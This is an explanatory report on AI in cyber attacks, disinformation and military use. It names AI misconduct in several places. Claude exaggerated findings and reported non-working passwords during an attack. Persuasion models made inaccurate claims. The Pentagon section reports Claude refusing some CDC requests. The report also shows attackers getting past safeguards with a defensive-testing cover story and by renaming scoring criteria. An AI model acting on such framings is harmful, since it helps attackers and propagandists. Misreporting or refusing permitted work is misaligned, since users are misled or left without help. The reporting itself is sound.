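Repairs came much more slowly than discoveries. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Part of the gap is timing, since most of the 90-day periods had not run out. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But some maintainers, already coping with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching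 over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale.

The vendor produced these figures about its own product, and the announcement also served as advertising. Mozilla's repairs and the outside firms' checks are harder to dismiss.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. Some of its tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

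A puzzle tests one skill at a time, so AISI also builds practice networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, adds industrial equipment. Both are weakly defended, and AISI warned in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. It has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the May results below.

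| Range | Model | Reported | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | every completed run |

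The time and money needed to attack Zero Energy also fell quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, while November's GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

Zorz also lists AISI's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one of Windows' main protections. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Probably the most important caveat is that the network had automated protection on its computers but no security team. A real team would have had most of a day to notice the intruder.

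Models' cyber abilities have improved faster than AISI estimated. In November 2025 it estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, but that this might have been a one-time jump. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy suggests that at least one more jump followed.

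Other testers found a similar but smaller gap between those two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, the difficulty labels may not reflect what is difficult for a model.

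In August, before launching Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI released Astra as its first model at that level. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing on which Mythos Preview had been the strongest model in May. The test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

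Many real networks are easier targets than these ranges. During security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

A company that hosts a model can sometimes see an attack in its own records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, a cover story that works because such testing looks so similar to an attack. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

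Much of the evidence from the second half of 2026 comes from governments. In August, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on Siemens industrial controllers, which run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries. The agencies called this an "active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The campaign relied on already known vulnerabilities.

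Officials most often mention Artex, a free tool that uses a language model to automate many stages of a break-in. Such programs exist for authorised security testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own network. The FBI said in an alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that various attackers had been using Artex since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Artex's developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

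On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost and greater speed largely to these ready-made attack programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and believed standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later tools may be quieter. The FBI says both state-backed groups and criminals use Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October.

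The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It said that campaigns since at least October had hit several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here is the term a Trump executive order tells agencies to use for AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) noted that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests, and also mentioned fears that AI could weaken internet encryption. A second US agency, which protects civilian government networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

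"Marked" and "numerous" are imprecise, and victims are most likely to notice and report noisy attacks. On 3 November, NCSC officials still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), but three weeks later the agency announced a rise that had begun in September. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using old flaws and had not yet started on the new ones, which fits the NCSC's description.

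### Attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin (2026) sets out Chismon's reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system the clear signal it needs to try again and improve. Defenders have no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that their defences held or that nobody attacked.

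Mistakes are also usually more serious for defenders than for attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and says that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy.

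His argument is strongest for people who run networks. It applies much less to people who write software, because they can test a repair on a copy, where a failure harms nobody. Mozilla's 271 repairs were of this kind. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. One good repair protects every user who installs it, and attackers can no longer use that flaw against them.

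Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, because developers will catch bugs before releasing their code. It also concedes that the period before then, when flaws are found quickly but patched slowly, "presents new risks". So it disagrees with Chismon mostly about how long that period will last. That depends partly on whether repairs remove flaws faster than new code adds them, which nobody has shown yet, and partly on whether companies ever update their old systems.

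### What a head start requires

The case for holding back a model like Mythos Preview is that defenders can use the delay. This works only if defenders get early access to the model, maintainers have time to write working patches, and users have time to install them.

Suppose a partner finds a flaw on its first day with the model and takes a week to confirm it. The maintainers then take the average two weeks to write a patch, and users get the customary 45 days to install it, for a total of 66 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Even for a flaw found on the day of the announcement, the installation period would have ended three days after the release. For one found in May, it would have ended weeks after. Fable 5's safeguards extended the head start, provided they held.

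Executive Order 14409 gives the government an even shorter review period of at most 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is long enough to agree on a model's risks and roll out fixes. The review also comes before other trusted partners receive the model, so most defenders would not have started work by the time it ended.

Few organisations get early access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the company was adding about 150 to the original 50. Many more depend on those 200 to make fixes and on their own staff to install them. Anthropic expected many other companies to build equally capable models soon, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, also warned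 that defenders have little time.

Even a longer head start with a better bug-finder would probably have done little against the attacks of autumn 2026, because most of them used weaknesses that were already known. Some of those weaknesses don't need a patch. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs. These might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI tool can now find them in minutes, and the owner could have run the same search before the attacker did.

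## How are they used in disinformation, and does it change minds?

Propagandists use language models mainly to write, translate and organise more material than they could before. Experiments show that talking to a model can shift people's political opinions, sometimes by ten points or more on a 100-point scale, but most of the operations discovered so far barely reached anyone. Propagandists often can't tell whether they changed anyone's mind, whereas hackers know when a break-in has worked. Researchers have nearly as much trouble telling, so the evidence on results is thinner here than in cyber security.

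Disinformation is false content that someone spreads knowing it is false. An influence operation is an organised, usually concealed effort to shape what a public believes or does, and its content may all be true. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of a hundred accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and push the same view over one week. These accounts would be an influence operation even if they posted accurate figures about electricity prices, because they hide who is behind them.

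A developer often cannot recognise such work from the request alone. In Kenya, one operator had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, many praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as to translate a text or build a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

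### What models have made cheaper

The clearest saving from using AI in disinformation is in writing. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency's software sent Claude standard templates and got back finished articles, many of them real journalists' stories rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Bangladesh, one man with 29 Claude accounts, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that produced 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time.

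Morgan Wack of Clemson University and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly, a Russian-backed propaganda site, published before and after its operators adopted AI tools. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, output doubled, and survey participants shown articles from both periods found the newer ones as persuasive as the older ones. This suggests that AI made the propaganda cheaper to produce but not more convincing. However, the study compares a single site before and after the change, so extra money or staff could account for part of the growth.

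Translation used to need people who knew the language well, and clumsy phrasing often gave foreign operations away. Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to work in six languages and planned to expand to 20. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes people prompting ChatGPT in Russian for articles in Argentinian Spanish. Operators now worry instead that their text will sound machine-written. One apparently had the em-dashes removed from an article for a Ghanaian news site, which garbled the text.

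Operators also use models to run fake personas and to write as real people. In a 2025 case, an influence-for-hire service used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. It kept a structured file on each one so that its views and history stayed consistent across platforms, according to Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas*. In a more elaborate case, people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it to write as him, and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know that Claude was involved.

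Some of the work is administrative. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required a radio station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and then score the staff's articles to help decide whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

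Models have helped much less with distribution, and operators still have to build, buy or borrow a following. OpenAI found an example in the output of Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. A user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The same model wrote all the tweets at the same time, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

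Measurements of these campaigns may even have become less reliable. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, with dashboards that recorded views and likes for each target. They showed millions of interactions for one senior official. The platform could also generate fake views, and someone had requested a million for the prime minister's account, so the dashboard figures would partly reflect fake activity the client had paid for.

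### How far the operations got

Both companies grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. Category One is content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories, up to Six, mean wider exposure. The table shows some cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Operation | Traced to | How it reached people | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
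| Kenyan tweets | One local operator | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One | Anthropic |
| 70 fake news sites | French advertising agency | Its own sites and X accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Malaysian platform | Istanbul technology company | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One local operator | Videos on three platforms | Three | Anthropic |
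| Articles by an invented academic | Probably Russia | African news websites | Low Four | OpenAI |
| Central African radio | Russian state-aligned group | Daily FM broadcasts | Four | Anthropic |

The two operations in Category Four used a radio station and established news websites. The academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", had a byline on 53 articles and claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, which appears to have no record of him. One of his operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. Anthropic concluded that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that it reached its widest real audiences through state broadcasters. None of these ratings measures whether anyone changed their mind.

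Reach is also the wrong measure for operations aimed at a small audience. Someone using an account that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Reaching a few dozen diplomats would have been enough, but Anthropic could not confirm whether the material reached them.

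Threat reports are limited because a company sees only what people do with its own model and loses track of the content once users take it elsewhere. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and catching an operation early makes them look good. However, Google's analysts saw a similar pattern in the use of Gemini. They reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of the influence-operation use they had found, and that operators mostly wanted help with research, drafting and translation.

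The Chinese cases suggest that much of the work happens outside ChatGPT. OpenAI banned an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the organisation's own machines. If the reports are accurate, the number of staff suggests that AI has not replaced people in these operations.

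In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an analysis of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which described a system for generating tailored propaganda and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or profiling people. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) calls this evidence of a campaign with "unprecedented scale and precision". But firms in this business have good reason to exaggerate to their clients, so company documents are better evidence of ambition than of results. The market seems to be growing. Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more companies to sell these services.

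NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reported that Graphika, a social media analytics company, studied nine established propaganda operations, including Chinese and Russian ones, and found that all of them used generative AI, often badly. Another, more inventive China-linked group used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party, and then to write an article about the "widespread backlash" against the game, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

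Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed people who make political content in Taiwan and India and people who defend against it. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes had obscured AI's more ordinary attraction, efficiency. This fits the threat reports, and it matters for control because efficiency doesn't require the best model. Apart from one case in which someone was copying a model's abilities, the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved older, weaker models rather than Fable or Mythos.

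### Getting chatbots to repeat it

Chatbots may give propagandists the distribution they lack. A claim that few people would believe from an unknown account may sound more reliable when a chatbot gives it as an answer. In one survey, two in five American voters had received election information through an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, is the best-known suspected attempt to exploit this. It republishes Kremlin material in huge quantities, and some researchers think it is aimed at the software that gathers text for AI models, a technique they call "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing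 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found disinformation in only 5% of answers. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, because NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread. That helps find failures, but it is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users encounter them.

Alyukov and colleagues also doubted that grooming was the cause. They thought chatbots cited these sites mostly when there was little else to cite, a situation known as a "data void".

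In October 2026, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day before X suspended the account, and researchers linked it to the Russian group Storm-1516. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Jessica Brandt, who once ran the US government's centre on foreign influence. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation. Brandt says it is unclear whether the group was targeting chatbots or got lucky. Chatbots are most vulnerable in the first hours after a false claim appears, when there is a data void because journalists have not yet published anything better.

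Domestic campaigners also want to influence the answers AI models give. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a tool from Run for Something, a left-wing American group, that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change those answers. This is much like the older practice of raising a website's Google ranking, but it becomes an influence operation when the people doing it hide who they are.

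### Democracies want these tools as well

American special forces have looked for similar abilities. The Intercept reported in October 2024 that a US Special Operations Command procurement document listed technology for creating convincing online personas, with pictures and video. The document does not show that anyone built or used the technology. Israel went further. In 2025 an American firm working for the Israeli government registered as a foreign agent, and its filing listed websites and content intended to influence the answers GPT models give. The filing made the sponsor public, but someone reading a chatbot's answer would be unlikely to know to look for it.

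Some wartime propaganda is posted openly, so viewers know who it comes from. Gateway Journalism Review, for example, describes the American president sharing videos that combine real bombing footage with scenes from films. Using covert tools is more awkward for a democratic government, because it also asks AI companies to help stop other states from using them.

### The elections of November 2026

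Most of the clearly documented AI content in the US midterm elections was domestic advertising. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project thought its count was almost certainly too low. The figures were reported by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has its own reasons to dwell on the troubles of American elections. They don't measure deception, since an ad that discloses its use of AI counts the same as one that fakes a rival embracing Hillary Clinton.

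Foreign groups were active too. In September the New York Times reported new Russian operations that used AI-generated material, according to *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (NV, 2026). In October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who considered Russia the most aggressive of the three countries. It also reported that officials were concerned that foreign groups would use ChatGPT and Claude to plan campaigns against the vote, though it was not clear that they were doing so.

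Nine days after the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that AI ads and foreign meddling had apparently not decided the result. Experts told the broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper division and less trust. They may be right, but that harm is even harder to measure than an effect on votes.

A classified US assessment of the 2024 election also found no evidence of successful foreign interference, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). This is reassuring about the voting itself, but it is weaker evidence that nobody changed their mind, since the assessment also concluded that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. The US government has also cut back the offices that look for such campaigns (Council on Foreign Relations, *Are the U.S. Midterms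 Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, 2026), so a lack of evidence counts for less than it would have a few years ago.

### What happens when people argue with a model

Experiments can isolate the effect of a conversation because researchers decide at random who has one. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), involved 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

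The best ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points on average. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Personalization and model size both mattered less than many people feared. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, so it could tailor its arguments, added less than half a point on average. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. Training aimed at persuasion could matter more than either. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would shift the person most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model from the previous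 year. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need hosted access to a frontier model.

#### More facts, fewer of them true

Models told to pack the conversation with facts were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. But they were also less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the team validated against professional checkers, rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under the fact-heavy instruction and 78% under the others. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

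The evidence suggests that lying doesn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of having to produce 25 claims in a few minutes, because the model runs out of good ones.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. The US shifts were smaller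 probably because Americans had already heard most of what there was to say about Trump. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), took this to mean that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in a model's knowledge.

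#### Against champions

Until recently, nobody knew whether these effects were large compared with human persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people in 18,978 text conversations. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

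| Human persuaders | Their own effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win £1,000. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of information it provides rather than from its rhetoric. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims.

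The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with Claude raised the average gift by about 21p, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

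### From a paid conversation to the open internet

The participants were paid to take part. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and no rival interrupted to argue the other side. Few people would give a stranger's political account on social media that much attention. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had consented to it. Chinese and European rules call for labels on some AI content, but these may not make much difference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

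A rough calculation shows how much an operation's effect on votes depends on holding people's attention. Suppose it contacts a million voters and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, stay for a full conversation. If the American effect of 3.9 points applies, each point means one more vote per hundred people (a generous assumption), and a third of the effect lasts until election day, the operation gains 20,000 × 0.039 × ⅓, or about 260 votes.

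| People who finish a conversation | Effect (points) | Share that lasts | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.9 | one third | 260 |
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 14% | 110 |
| 20,000 | 10 | one third | 670 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | one third | 13,000 |

The 14% is the share that lasted in the longer follow-up, and the ten points come from Canada and Poland. The 2% is a guess, and the estimate rises and falls with it. The estimate also ignores any chatbot the other side may use. In most elections 260 votes would not change the result, although George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

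The last row describes something an AI company could do but a covert operation could hardly achieve. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, without having to be lured into it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls the models could decide which positions they argue for. A slight political bias in a popular chatbot could matter more than a large network of fake accounts. The effects of repeated conversations might also add up, but nobody has tested that yet.

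### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warned in *Science* of "AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories, coordinate, and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. They worry more that hundreds of bots will create the appearance of a consensus than that one bot will win an argument. People often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others seem to think. If the others are fake, a fringe view can look popular, and someone who holds the majority view may keep quiet.

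Parts of this already exist. The People's Mojahedin operation shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without someone directing every session. The French agency's network was cruder, and was exposed because it published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A swarm that varied its wording and timing would be harder to spot. Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen similarly told Xinhua that operators can keep changing a post slightly until some version gets past moderation.

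Other researchers think such warnings go beyond the evidence. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in the *Misinformation Review* in 2023 that people already have access to far more misinformation than they consume. In their view, demand limits its influence and is concentrated in a small, committed minority, so most of the misinformation AI adds will go unread. Their article predates the persuasion experiments, so it could not account for how well models would do in conversation. But the threat reports tend to support their main argument, because they describe a sharp rise in output and mostly no matching rise in audiences.

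The dispute is over whether fake people can gain attention that fake articles did not. Persuasion experiments can't settle it because they test one person talking with one model, whereas a swarm works by simulating a crowd. The published cases can't fully settle it either, since investigators tend to catch the clumsy operations. Still, a swarm needs accounts that platforms will tolerate and real users will notice. The Malaysian platform had to warm up each of its thousand accounts before using it and keep changing their internet addresses, and it still never spread into a genuine community. Schroeder and colleagues describe a plausible danger, but no published case yet shows a swarm changing what large numbers of people believe. Social media companies are best placed to find such a case because they can see both the fake accounts and what real users do after encountering them.

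## Who decides the limits on military use?

As a paying customer, an army can ask an AI developer to change its rules, whereas hackers and propagandists break them in secret. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to change its rules in late 2025. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, and in March 2026 the department designated it a national security risk under two laws. One court has struck down the first designation, but another has upheld the second, which remains in force.

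### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), the government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

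Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its terms for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model might pick a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it are met and launch the strike by itself. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits.

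In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, made this general policy by ordering that every department contract to buy AI include "any lawful use" language.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. By the company's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Lin pointed out, the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard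 to reconcile with calling it a danger.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying in a public statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

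The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### The argument on each side

A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told a court that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns about an operation and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The government pointed to several incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor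 about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a website that follows AI lawsuits. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 is more damaging. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If he is right, officers might have had to call the company while missiles were in flight.

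The government's supporters also make a democratic argument, which would hold even if Claude worked perfectly. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but they have no power to remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief on the government's side in the Washington appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said a company that embeds itself in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

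Anthropic defended its two prohibitions on different grounds. It said that training and testing Claude had shown the model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing its military expertise. The experiments in which models gave different answers to the same nuclear crisis lend this some support.

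Anthropic argued that surveillance law lags behind the technology. Suppose an agency lawfully buys phone-location records for a whole city. A team of analysts might use them to track a few hundred people, but a model could write a short biography of everyone in the city. That might not break any law Congress wrote with human analysts in mind, in which case "all lawful uses" would permit something legislators never considered.

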